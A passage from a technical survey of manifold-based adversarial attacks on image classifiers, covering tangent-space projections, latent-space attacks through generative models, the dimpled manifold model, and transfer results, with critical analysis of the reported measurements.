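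All of these methods return the image to the decoder's manifold rather than the true one. Stutz and colleagues note that the resulting changes to the image are meaningful only if the learned class manifolds approximate the true ones well.

### Denoising

A diffusion model's denoiser, whose Jacobian approximates P, can also serve as the return step. Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Landing with the Score*, prove that an ideal denoiser for low noise moves a point near the manifold approximately to the nearest point on it. If v is the denoiser and v′ its Jacobian, an attacker could adapt their update by changing a sign, so that it raises the loss:

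x(t+1) = v( x(t) + α v′(x(t)) g(t) ).

For data spread evenly around the unit circle and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the ideal denoiser moves a point at distance 1.41 from the centre to distance 0.996. The result is slightly inside the circle because the denoiser averages over a short arc. The centre has no unique nearest point on the circle, and the denoiser leaves it in place. The theorem therefore covers only a tube around the manifold that is narrower than the reach.

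The convergence guarantee also assumes that the trained network and its Jacobian are accurate throughout this tube, which Kharitenko and colleagues call a rather strong assumption. They tested the method on sets of orthogonal matrices and on the control of a simulated double pendulum and car. In one control task, the intermediate solutions moved far from the manifold before the algorithm recovered. They did not test the method on images or classifiers, so its value for attacks is unknown.

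### The Nyström projection

Mahler and colleagues return images to the manifold without a neural network. They start from the smooth functions on the dataset that also supply their tangent vectors. Each function φ has a value at every training image xⱼ, and the Nyström extension, a standard interpolation method, gives it a value at any other image x:

φ(x) = (1/λ) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ) φ(xⱼ).

The weights k(x, xⱼ) sum to 1 and are largest for the training images closest to x. Averaging flattens the function, and dividing by its eigenvalue λ restores its amplitude.

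The new idea is to treat the images themselves as functions on the dataset. The brightness of one particular pixel has a value at every training image, so the same method can extend it to new images. Doing this for all pixels gives the Nyström projection:

N(x) = Σ cₗ φₗ(x), with cₗ = Σᵢ xᵢ φₗ(xᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the smoothest few functions. On a circle, the smooth functions cos θ and sin θ are also the two coordinates of each point, so they are enough to rebuild the whole circle. Using few functions filters out noise. With 20 of them, Mahler and colleagues recovered a smooth circle from noisy points.

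The output of N is another image, so an attacker can apply N repeatedly to bring a distant point closer to the manifold. Mahler and colleagues observe that the projection lands near the closest point on the manifold, but they have no proof and describe its behaviour off the manifold as an open research area. *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)* (2017) reports that the ordinary Nyström extension works poorly for points farther from the data than the width of the weighting function. Mahler and colleagues avoid this by adapting the width to the local spacing of the data. In their comparison on a circle in the plane, the adaptive version stayed smooth far from the data and the fixed-width version did not, but this is weak evidence about images with tens of thousands of pixel values. The projection is also a weighted sum of training images, so a view between two sampled viewpoints becomes a blend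 of its neighbours.

### The complete attack

The algorithm of Mahler and colleagues combines this projection with PGD:

1. Apply the Nyström projection to the starting image to find its position on the learned manifold of its class.
2. Take the two smoothest vector fields at that position and orthonormalise them to get a basis for the tangent plane.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the current image.
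4. Project the gradient onto the tangent plane.
5. Multiply the result by a fixed number and add it to the image.
6. Apply the Nyström projection to return the image to the manifold.
7. Stop if the classifier now gives the wrong label, and otherwise go back to step 3.

The 2023 preprint describes repeating the whole procedure, including the computation of the tangent vectors. In the 2024 published version, Mahler and colleagues keep the original basis throughout, because updating it made no appreciable difference after the return to the manifold. The circle example suggests that this can work because an outdated tangent slows the attacker but does not prevent the return. An outdated tangent would matter more on a longer path or a more sharply curved manifold, where the old tangent plane could exclude the most damaging direction.

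The attack does not limit pixel distance and relies on the class manifold to preserve the true label. The Nyström extension gives the viewing angles of each new image, because these are also functions on the dataset. The attacker can therefore describe an adversarial example as a particular view of the vehicle.

### Two demonstrations on rendered vehicles

Mahler and colleagues tested the attack on images of seven types of vehicle, including a pickup truck, a sedan and a forklift, rendered with Microsoft's AirSim simulator. Two angles determine the viewpoint, the azimuth (the direction around the vehicle) and the look-down angle. The first classifier was a VGG11, a standard convolutional network, trained on views from every azimuth but only at look-down angles from 10 to 30 degrees.

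Mahler and colleagues started the attack from a view of a pickup truck at a look-down angle of 30 degrees and an azimuth of 100 degrees, which they chose because it was near a decision boundary. By step 5, the attack had reached a misclassified image at a look-down angle of 39.36 degrees and an azimuth of 101.22 degrees. They had also run the classifier on views from all the sampled angles, and the results confirmed that it misclassified the truck in that region.

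This run used a multiplier of about 2.4 million (10^6.38) because the raw gradient was small and lay almost entirely outside the tangent plane. Without the projection, the step would have been about 2,400 long, while an all-black and an all-white image of 128 by 128 colour pixels are only 222 apart if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Much of the shrinkage from projection would occur for almost any gradient, since a random direction in the space of 49,152 pixel values keeps only about 0.6 per cent of its length when projected onto a given plane.

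The result reveals little about the classifier's weaknesses on familiar images. Mahler and colleagues built the manifold from look-down angles of 0 to 40 degrees, and the adversarial image is more than nine degrees steeper than any view they used to train the network. They accept that such images would not be valid for adversarial training. With only two angles to vary, an attacker could also find the error by testing every stored view, as Mahler and colleagues did to make their map.

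A second run avoids the first of these problems. Mahler and colleagues trained a smaller network on look-down angles of 20 to 30 degrees, using adversarial examples after the sixth of 100 passes through the data, and built the manifold only from views within that range. Starting from an image of a luxury SUV at a look-down angle of 20 degrees and an azimuth of 150 degrees, the attack reached an image that the network labelled a box truck. The adversarial images often showed a reflection on the side of the vehicle. Mahler and colleagues found that reflections were rare in the training images and commonly caused the network to misclassify the SUV as a white box truck. The attack exposed a specific weakness that unconstrained pixel changes would probably have hidden.

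Both results are single demonstrations. Mahler and colleagues do not report how often the attack succeeds over many starting images, or how it compares with ordinary PGD or with the same attack without the return step.

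## How much of an ordinary attack lies in the tangent space

Ordinary PGD can change an image in any direction, so its perturbation usually has both a tangent part and a normal part. The size of the tangent part indicates how much an attacker gives up by staying in the tangent space. To measure it, a researcher runs PGD without a tangent constraint until it finds a perturbation d that changes the classifier's answer, computes the tangent part Pd, and divides the two lengths:

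R = ‖d‖ / ‖Pd‖.

R is 1 if the whole perturbation is tangent, and it grows without limit as the perturbation turns towards the normal space. The tangent part accounts for 1/R² of the perturbation's squared length. For example, if R = 2, the tangent part accounts for a quarter of the squared length, and the perturbation lies at 60 degrees to the tangent space.

### The ratio for a random vector

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a given low-dimensional subspace. An attack's R is therefore evidence about the classifier only if it differs from the R of a random vector.

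Let r be a vector of n independent entries, each with a standard normal distribution. This distribution looks the same from every orientation, so one can rotate the axes until the first k of them span the tangent space. The tangent part's share of the squared length is then

(r₁² + … + r_k²) / (r₁² + … + r_n²).

All n entries have the same average share, and the shares add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. The tangent share therefore averages exactly k/n, which makes the tangent part about √(k/n) times as long as the whole vector and gives

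R ≈ √(n/k).

For MNIST with 16 tangent directions, this is √(784/16) = 7, so a random vector lies about 82 degrees from the tangent space.

Shamir and colleagues use the same formula, but one step of their derivation replaces the average of a quotient with the quotient of the averages. √(n/k) is a lower bound on the average R, because 1/√s is convex in the tangent share s, but they conclude that it is an upper bound. The exact average for MNIST is about 7.3. The error is even smaller for their other datasets, so it does not affect their comparisons.

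### The measured ratios

Shamir and colleagues measured R for a small fully connected network on MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, on ImageNet. They took the tangent spaces from autoencoders. On CIFAR-10 they attacked only images of planes and cars, and on ImageNet only goldfish and white sharks.

They also measured how much the tangent part contributes to the change in the classifier's output. The effect of a perturbation is how much it raises the new class's raw score (before conversion to probabilities) relative to the original class's. The last column of the table gives the effect of Pd alone as a percentage of the effect of d. The two columns of shares follow from the ratios.

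| Dataset | Measured R | Random R | Tangent share of squared length | Random share | Effect of tangent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2% |

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were more perpendicular to the tangent space than a random vector would be, but on MNIST and ImageNet they were less so. The ratios therefore do not show that adversarial perturbations generally tend toward normal directions. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier does well on it, but that explanation does not obviously extend to ImageNet.

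If d points roughly along the gradient, the same figures give the classifier's sensitivity per direction. On MNIST, 16 tangent directions hold 7.4 per cent of the squared length, and 768 normal directions share the other 92.6 per cent. The classifier is therefore about twice as sensitive to a typical tangent direction as to a typical normal one. This ratio is about 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet. The perturbations lie mostly in normal directions because there are 23 to 48 times as many of them as tangent directions.

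The small effects in the last column add little to this. For a classifier that is linear near the image, and a perturbation along its gradient g, the tangent part's share of the effect is

g·Pg / g·g = ‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖² = 1/R².

This predicts effects of 7.4, 3.2 and 3.3 per cent, close to the measured 8, 4 and 2 per cent.

### Attacks confined to one part

Shamir and colleagues also compared ordinary PGD with their separate tangent and normal attacks. As noted earlier, the tangent-constrained attack moved the image by an average of 3.68 on MNIST, 1.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.849 on ImageNet. (R for MNIST is also 3.68, by coincidence.) Ordinary PGD moved it by about 1.01, 0.30 and 0.15. The next table gives the distances as percentages of these unconstrained distances.

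| Dataset | Normal only | Tangent only | Tangent only, predicted from R | Random subspace of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 103% | 364% | 368% | 700% |
| CIFAR-10 | 101% | 623% | 559% | 490% |
| ImageNet | 102% | 570% | 550% | 648% |

The predictions again assume that the classifier is locally linear. A tangent step must then be R = ‖g‖ / ‖Pg‖ times as long as an ordinary step to achieve the same gain, and the normal attack should need between 102 and 104 per cent of the unconstrained distance. The measurements agree well with these predictions, so the length ratios, the effects and the attack distances are largely three measurements of the same result.

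Removing the tangent part barely lengthens the attack, while removing the normal part makes it about four to six times as long. However, confining the attack to a random subspace of the same dimension would lengthen it by a similar amount. The autoencoder's directions are about twice as useful to the attacker as random ones on MNIST, slightly more useful on ImageNet and less useful on CIFAR-10.

All these figures depend on the estimated tangent space, which may be too large and belongs to a reconstruction rather than to the image. Suppose ImageNet's true tangent space has 43 dimensions, Pope and colleagues' highest estimate, and lies inside the autoencoder's 3,584-dimensional tangent space. The measured tangent share exceeds the random share by about 0.9 percentage points. If this entire excess lay in the 43 true directions, they would contain more than 30 times their random share. The published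 ratio would be the same if they contained none of the perturbation.

### What the tangent part looks like

Shamir and colleagues also displayed the normal and tangent parts as images, with the contrast amplified. In one example, PGD made the MNIST network label an 8 as a 2. The normal part was hard to interpret. The tangent part darkened the strokes that someone would have to erase to turn the 8 into a 2. In other examples, it erased the bottom of the ring in a 9 that became a 7, and coloured the grass around a plane blue when the network's label changed to "ship".

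Attacks confined to the tangent space produced similar images. One recoloured a plane and shortened its wings until the network labelled it a bird. On ImageNet the changes were much harder to see, because a perturbation of length 0.85 is spread over 150,528 values. In one photograph of a shark, the attack turned a small object in its jaws orange, and the network labelled the image "goldfish".

These pictures are suggestive, but part of their appearance comes from the projection. Every tangent vector is a weighted sum of the decoder's difference images, which consist of strokes, edges and patches of colour. Random noise would also look less like noise after projection onto the tangent space, so a projected perturbation should be compared with projected noise. The bird is also puzzling, since the autoencoder had trained only on planes and cars and had no examples of how birds vary.

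Recognisable features can also appear in the normal part. When Shamir and colleagues attacked an image of a 1 to get it classified as an 8, the tangent-constrained attack changed the thickness of the stroke. The attack confined to the normal space added two dark holes where an 8 has its loops.

A tangent perturbation can also change the true label. Completely opening both loops of an 8 would produce a real 2, and closing the loop of a 5 produces a 6. The MNIST autoencoder covers all ten digits, so some of the successful attacks, which have an average distance of 3.68, may not be classifier errors.

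### Distance to a known manifold

FONTS, the artificial dataset of transformed letters, allows a more direct measurement because its exact decoder is available. Stutz and colleagues attacked a classifier on it using PGD with an l-infinity perturbation limit of 0.3. For each adversarial example, they kept the font and letter fixed and searched over the six transformation parameters for the closest image on the manifold. The search almost always returned the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was nearly equal to the length of the perturbation, as it would be if the perturbation were perpendicular to the manifold.

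On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues estimated the manifold from 50 neighbouring images and again found that an ordinary adversarial example's distance from it matched the length of the perturbation. Adversarial examples found by searching a generative model's latent space were visibly closer to the estimated manifold. The paper's histograms of these distances include about 4,000 ordinary adversarial examples for each dataset. A different attack, which minimises the l2 norm of the perturbation, also produced examples off the manifold.

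Random noise would also lie mostly outside the tangent space. With six tangent directions out of 784, the normal component of a random vector has about 99.6 per cent of the vector's length, and with 50 directions it has about 97 per cent. The histograms therefore show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that they leave it at a steeper angle than random noise does.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a steep angle. If the loss is constant on the manifold near x, its derivative along every tangent direction is zero, so the gradient is normal to the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on nearly all real images, so its loss is approximately constant on the manifold, and they infer that the gradient is approximately normal.

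This inference can fail, because a loss that is nearly constant along the manifold may be nearly constant in every other direction too. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class near −10 and the other near 10, and the classifier's log-odds for the second class equal x₁. The loss at (10, 0) is about 0.000045 and barely changes nearby, yet its gradient is entirely tangent to the axis. The gradient is tiny, but that doesn't protect the classifier, because PGD rescales each step.

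### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues explain adversarial examples with the dimpled manifold model. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface on which it is undecided between two classes. In their model, this boundary lies almost flat against the image manifold, with shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. A common mental picture instead places the two classes in separate regions, with the boundary running between them, far from most images.

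For example, suppose all images lie on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, with cats and dogs scattered across it. The classifier could separate them with vertical walls, but these would need many sharp turns. It could also use a nearly horizontal boundary that dips just below each cat and rises just above each dog. Everything above the boundary counts as a cat and everything below it as a dog. An attacker can then make the classifier label a cat as a dog by moving the image slightly downwards, which does not make it look more like a dog.

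In the model, training has two phases: the boundary first approaches the manifold, usually within a few passes through the data, and then slowly forms dimples. The classifier's scores change steeply in the vertical direction, so shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes, and adversarial perturbations are small. Shamir and colleagues observed both phases when they trained a two-layer network on points along a line in a plane and on points in a flat sheet in three dimensions.

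They also use the model to explain a surprising result of Ilyas and colleagues, in a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train a first network on ordinary images.
2. Perturb each cat until this network labels it guacamole, and each guacamole until the network labels it a cat.
3. Train a second network on only these perturbed images, with the wrong labels.
4. Test the second network on ordinary images.

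The second network labels many of the ordinary cat images correctly, although every training image that looked like a cat was labeled "guacamole". In the dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, to a point ε below the boundary. The second network is trained to classify these points as guacamole, so its boundary passes about ε above them, where the first boundary was. The same argument applies to the guacamole images, with up and down reversed.

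Ilyas and colleagues explain the result without using a manifold. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the class but that people ignore. The attack adds guacamole patterns to the cat images and cat patterns to the guacamole images, and the second network learns these patterns. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible, and roughly equate normal directions with the patterns that people ignore.

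The evidence for the model is much stronger in two and three dimensions than for real images. In the artificial experiments, the data have exactly one normal direction, so a boundary can pass above or below each point, whereas a photograph has thousands of normal directions. The model also predicts steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold, but the measured ratios imply that a typical normal direction is only slightly steeper than a typical tangent one on CIFAR-10 and less steep on MNIST and ImageNet. The autoencoders may have overestimated the tangent space and counted some steep normal directions as tangent, which could explain this discrepancy, but we can't tell from the ratios whether they did.

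Shamir and colleagues also measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary as a ResNet-50 trained. The distance fell sharply in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as we would expect from the two phases. But to first order, this distance is the difference between the two highest class scores divided by the length of that difference's gradient, so it falls whenever the gradient grows faster than the difference, whatever the gradient's direction.

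### Alignment between gradients and a generator's tangent space

Peng and colleagues made a similar measurement on face classifiers, using the loss gradient g instead of a finished perturbation. Their alignment score is

‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖,

the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space. A random vector scores about √(k/n), the inverse of its R. They took most of these measurements during a privacy attack through a generator's latent space, and computed P from the generator's Jacobian.

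A random vector scores about 0.090 for a generator with 100 latent numbers and 64-by-64 colour images, and about 0.058 for another with 512 latent numbers and larger images. The measured scores were only slightly higher. They stayed low as the search made the classifier more confident, so high confidence did not require a gradient that pointed along the manifold.

Two standard classifiers scored about 0.15 and 0.18 on real training images, with tangent spaces from the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion. The random score is about 0.14, because this autoencoder has 256 latent numbers for 12,288 pixel values. Converted to the same scale, the ratios of Shamir and colleagues are about 0.27 for MNIST (random score 0.14), 0.18 for CIFAR-10 (0.20) and 0.18 for ImageNet (0.15). All of these scores except MNIST's are close to chance, and all except CIFAR-10's are above it.

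Peng and colleagues fine-tuned one of the face classifiers with an extra reward for alignment, which raised its score from 0.175 to 0.339 but lowered its test accuracy from 96.5 to 93.8 per cent. They also raised the score without retraining, by averaging the gradient over 50 copies of the image with added noise or small changes such as crops and rotations. An attacker without an estimate of the tangent space could use the same averaging to make a perturbation more tangent.

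### How many images a network accepts as a class

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the size of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call such a set the network's perceptual manifold. For the class "cat", it contains every image x with p(cat | x) above 0.9. To sample from it, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the cat probability until it passes 0.9.

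They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal component. If the variance is equal in m directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is m. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples for each class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a class had a ratio of about 10. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images.

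Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the network's cat set extends through nearly all of pixel space, every dog image is likely to be near some part of it. A short path to the cat set would then be mostly normal because most directions are, even if the network isn't especially sensitive to normal directions. This explanation fits the near-chance ratios better than the dimpled manifold model does.

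To test the idea, they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public robustness leaderboard. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets for cat, dog and the other classes, and these sets lay farther from random noise images. Even for the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. Nearly all the sampled images looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

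The sampling procedure complicates this comparison because it stops as soon as the network becomes confident. If a network is easy to fool, the final image differs little from the starting noise, and independent noise images have a participation ratio close to the maximum. A high measured dimension may therefore partly result from fragility instead of causing it. Also, when the classifier is continuous, any set of the form p(cat | x) > 0.9 has full dimension locally, because every sufficiently small change keeps the probability above 0.9. The estimates therefore describe how widely the samples spread, not the dimension of a surface with a tangent space.

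Salvatore and colleagues also derive a formula for an idealised class set shaped like an ellipsoid. In their simulation with 3,072 pixel values, the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, more than 20 times the 0.30 that PGD needed on CIFAR-10 in Shamir and colleagues' experiments. The ellipsoid illustrates why a higher dimension brings the set closer, but not why adversarial perturbations are so small.

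### Transfer to other classifiers

An adversarial example transfers if it fools a classifier that the attacker did not use to make it. Shamir and colleagues say the main problem their model leaves open is transfer between different kinds of classifier. Two later papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether leaving the manifold helps an example transfer.

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study two-class classifiers of the form

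f(x) = b(x) φ(x),

where the sign of f gives the class. The factor b depends on which of two learned regions of the manifold is closer to x. The factor φ depends only on the distance s from x to the manifold:

φ = (r − s) / (r + s).

It is 1 on the manifold, falls to zero at distance r, and is negative beyond that. A point farther than r from the manifold therefore gets the opposite of the label that b alone would give.

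For example, suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class to the left of −1 and the other to the right of 1, and r is 0.1. Moving a data point up by 0.2 makes φ equal to −1/3, which reverses the label. The same movement reverses the label from any other classifier with the same φ, even one that has learned the two classes the wrong way round.

The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose that the source and target share φ, the target is accurate on clean data, and the attacker's size limit is small relative to the separation between the classes. Then every adversarial example for the source transfers to the target, provided it started from a point in a region the source has learned. A permitted perturbation is too short to change the sign of b, so it must have changed the sign of φ, which both classifiers share. The theorem explains why adversarial examples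 from an inaccurate source can still transfer.

Chen and Liu also show when transfer fails. If φ is instead 1 throughout a tube around the regions each classifier has learned, moving straight off the manifold no longer reverses the label. Adversarial examples that start well inside the true classes, at points the source has learned, then cannot transfer. Their third result is that every data point has an adversarial example off the manifold if r is smaller than both the attacker's limit and the manifold's reach. The reach matters because, on a sharply folded manifold, an attacker moving away from one part may come close to another, where φ is positive again.

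The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumption that both classifiers have the same φ. For ReLU networks that only approximate such classifiers, Chen and Liu prove a weaker statement, which limits the target's confidence in its original answer but does not guarantee that the answer changes. The form of φ is also unrealistic in that every normal step slightly longer than r reverses the label, even if its direction is random, whereas real classifiers withstand random noise much larger than an adversarial perturbation.

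Liu and colleagues argue, on the contrary, that an attack that drifts into normal directions exploits weaknesses peculiar to the source model, because different classifiers tend to agree near the manifold and disagree away from it. Their method cleans the perturbed image before computing the loss, and also searches for a better starting perturbation. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images and tested the perturbed images on 12 other classifiers. The method raised the success rate, averaged over 16 versions of the attack, from 22.5 to 39.3 per cent.

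The cleaning step accounts for only part of this gain. When Liu and colleagues added it to plain PGD, the average success rate rose from 15.2 to 20.2 per cent. Searching for a better starting point gave almost the same improvement by itself, and using both raised the rate to 28.6 per cent.

The default cleaning operation is resizing, which Liu and colleagues describe as an empirical approximation. Resizing removes fine detail, both normal and tangent. It removes faint speckle, but also some of the sharp, thin pattern produced by moving an edge sideways by one pixel, which is a tangent change. The improvement could therefore come from smoother perturbations, which may work on a wider range of classifiers, rather than from a larger tangent share. Some diffusion models used for cleaning raised the success rate by a further four to five percentage points. These models may follow the manifold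 more closely, but they also remove fine detail.

The two results are compatible if classifiers share only some of their weaknesses in the normal directions. The theorem describes the shared ones, and cleaning may suppress the rest. A direct test would split the same perturbation into its tangent and normal parts, rescale both to equal length, and try each on other classifiers. It would also need random subspaces of the same dimension as the tangent space for comparison.

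## Attacks through the latent space of a generative model

A generative-model attack changes an image's latent code and decodes the result, so the attacker never has to estimate a tangent space. It works as follows:

1. Find a latent code z for which the decoded image D(z) is close to the starting image x.
2. Add a small random change η to the code.
3. Decode z + η and compute the classifier's loss on the resulting image.
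4. Backpropagate through the classifier and the decoder to get the gradient of the loss with respect to η.
5. Move η in a direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the latent limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the classifier gives a wrong label or the steps run out.

An autoencoder's encoder computes z from x in one pass. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a decoder, called the generator, and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A GAN usually has no encoder, so the attacker has to search for the code z whose generated image best matches x.

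To first order, a plain gradient step on the code moves the image along JJᵀg, as derived earlier. Clipping is easy under an l-infinity limit on the code, because each coordinate of the code has its own permitted range. A tangent-constrained attack with an l-infinity limit on the pixels would need a linear program.

### A separate generator for each class

Stutz and colleagues solve the problem

maximise L(D(z + η), y), subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ 0.3 and |zᵢ + ηᵢ| ≤ 2 for each of ten latent numbers.

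D, the decoder for the image's own class, is part of a VAE-GAN, which combines a variational autoencoder (VAE) with a GAN's discriminator. A VAE's encoder gives a mean and a variance for each latent variable, and training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution. The discriminator pushes the decoder to produce realistic images. About 95 per cent of a standard normal distribution lies between −2 and 2, so the second constraint keeps the code in a range where the decoder has had plenty of training.

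Stutz and colleagues run the attack for up to 40 steps from each of five random starting perturbations and stop at the first wrong label. They still find latent-space adversarial examples much harder to obtain than ordinary ones.

Latent-space attacks usually change images in ways that are easy to describe. On FONTS, where the exact decoder is available, the attack shifts, shears, rescales or rotates the letter. With learned decoders, it often alters a character's boldness or a small detail. It removed the tail of a handwritten 8 in one example and the collar of a pullover in another. On the same images, ordinary PGD added what looks like random noise.

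The quality of the decoder limits the quality of the results. One attack on FONTS through a learned decoder produced a misshapen "A" that the true transformations could not have made. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, most of the adversarial faces were not very realistic.

### Success rates on ordinary classifiers

Xiao and colleagues use a conditional VAE, a single model that receives the class label as an extra input. They attack its latent code with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-size step. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained without adversarial examples, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The ImageNet results come from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020), which used a GAN and only ten broad groups of ImageNet classes.

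| Dataset | No attack | Pixel FGSM | Latent FGSM | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 47.38% | 42.37% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 15.08% | 7.07% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.26% | 9.13% | 1.67% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| ImageNet, ten groups | 74.72% | 2.59% | not available | 0.00% | 0.26% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones. Their main table covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For PGD on ordinary classifiers, it supports this conclusion only on CIFAR-10, where the latent attack leads by two percentage points. More steps or random restarts could easily change a gap that small. Pixel PGD was clearly stronger on MNIST, and both attacks fooled the classifier almost every time on the ImageNet groups. The CIFAR-100 results, from an appendix, favour the latent attack. The conclusion also rests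 on results for adversarially trained classifiers.

Blur may explain part of the latent attack's success on the two CIFAR datasets. Xiao and colleagues say that their VAE was not good enough for CIFAR-10 and that even small latent changes produced blurred images. A classifier trained on sharp photographs may misclassify blurred ones even without an attack. The results do not include accuracy on images that the VAE encoded and decoded without a latent perturbation, so it is unclear how many errors the perturbation caused.

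Success rates are even harder to interpret when the attacker also trains the classifier. Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, trained a GAN to make adversarial images without a norm limit. They report that 92.86 per cent of its MNIST images and 85.74 per cent of its CIFAR-10 images received the label the attacker wanted. But the classifier was the GAN's own discriminator, which had learned during training to give generated images that label, so an independent classifier might be much harder to fool.

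### Why latent and pixel limits are not comparable

Xiao and colleagues limited pixel PGD to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and latent PGD to 1 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. These limits do not show which attack could change the images more, because the effect of a latent step of a given size depends on the decoder.

Training a VAE's codes towards a standard normal distribution sets their overall scale, but it doesn't determine how far a latent step moves a particular image. If the decoder's Jacobian has singular values of 20 and 0.5, a latent step of length 0.3 changes the image by about 6 in one latent direction and 0.15 in another. A limit on pixel changes could therefore exclude the first step and allow the second.

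The choice of limits can therefore determine which attack looks stronger. Xiao and colleagues chose their latent limits by the quality of the decoded images, and they note that the results can be far from the originals in pixel space. Loosening the limits would raise the attack's success rate, until the images no longer belonged to their original class. The CIFAR-10 figures thus do not show that the classifier is weaker along the manifold than away from it. A more informative comparison would match the attacks on pixel distance, or on the share of images that people still assign to the original class.

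Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, use human judgement to define adversarial examples for attacks without a pixel limit. They include attacks with a latent limit, since this leaves the pixel changes unconstrained. Their definition has three conditions:

- People most often give the perturbed image the same label as the original.
- The classifier gives it a different label.
- People's average rating of how modified the image looks is within a set tolerance of their average rating for real images.

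A study with 346 participants tested six attacks, three that used diffusion models and three that changed colours, and none met the third condition. That condition compares the perturbed images with real images in general, so a realistic image could pass even if it obviously differed from the original. The result is therefore evidence about the manifold as well as about visibility. The diffusion-based attacks probably failed because their images had left the manifold of real photographs in ways that people could notice.

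An attacker can also search in latent space while measuring the perturbation in pixels. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, do this with the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They choose the code z that minimises

−(average classifier loss) + 10 · (1/n) Σ max(0, |D(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε),

where n is the number of pixel values and ε is 16/255. The average is over randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded image. The second term is zero when every pixel is within the limit and grows as pixels exceed it. Shaar and colleagues prefer this penalty to clipping because, as they point out, clipping a latent code has no principled connection to an l-infinity limit on pixels.

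The penalty does not enforce the limit strictly. A change that exceeds the limit by 0.05 at every pixel would be nearly twice the permitted size but add only 0.5 to the objective, which a modest rise in the classifier's loss would outweigh. This matters when comparing the attack with others that obey a hard limit.

Shaar and colleagues made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images using a ResNet-50, then tested them on other classifiers. The examples fooled four transformer-based classifiers 86.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.8 per cent for the best earlier attack. But an earlier attack, P2FA, did better on four other convolutional networks. Shaar and colleagues attribute their attack's success to the decoder's tendency to produce smooth, low-frequency changes. The constraint may be better described as smoothness than as staying on the image manifold, because the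 VAE represents each 256-by-256 image with 4,096 numbers and most combinations of them do not decode to a plausible photograph. Stable Diffusion relies on its diffusion model to find the combinations that do.

### Images with exact latent codes

Starting an attack from a reconstruction introduces the gap described earlier. Xiao and colleagues illustrate what a reconstruction can lose by analysing a linear VAE. If the data have variance λ along a latent direction and the model treats a variance of σ² as noise, encoding and decoding multiply an image's deviation from the mean in that direction by (λ − σ²)/λ. They also remove any deviation outside the latent directions. With σ² = 0.1, the reconstruction keeps 90 per cent of the deviation along a direction with λ = 1, and half of it along one with λ = 0.2.

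Lin and colleagues avoid this error by replacing the photographs with images that a generator can produce exactly. They selected 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from the ten ImageNet groups and trained a StyleGAN on the training images. StyleGAN is a GAN that first turns random numbers into a style code w, then turns w into an image. For each photograph x, they searched for the w that minimises

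LPIPS(D(w), x) + ‖D(w) − x‖₁.

LPIPS measures the difference between two images using the internal features of a neural network, and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. Lin and colleagues then replaced x with D(w), kept the photograph's label, and called the resulting dataset On-Manifold ImageNet. They explain that the published version of the paper uses an extended style code because it makes photographs easier to match.

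The latent attack allows each entry of w to change by up to 0.02. It reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 74.72 to 0.26 per cent in 50 steps. Inversion error cannot explain any of this drop, because the unperturbed images come from the same generator, so their latent codes are exact. On-Manifold ImageNet therefore gives much better evidence than the CIFAR-10 experiment that small latent changes can make an ordinary classifier fail.

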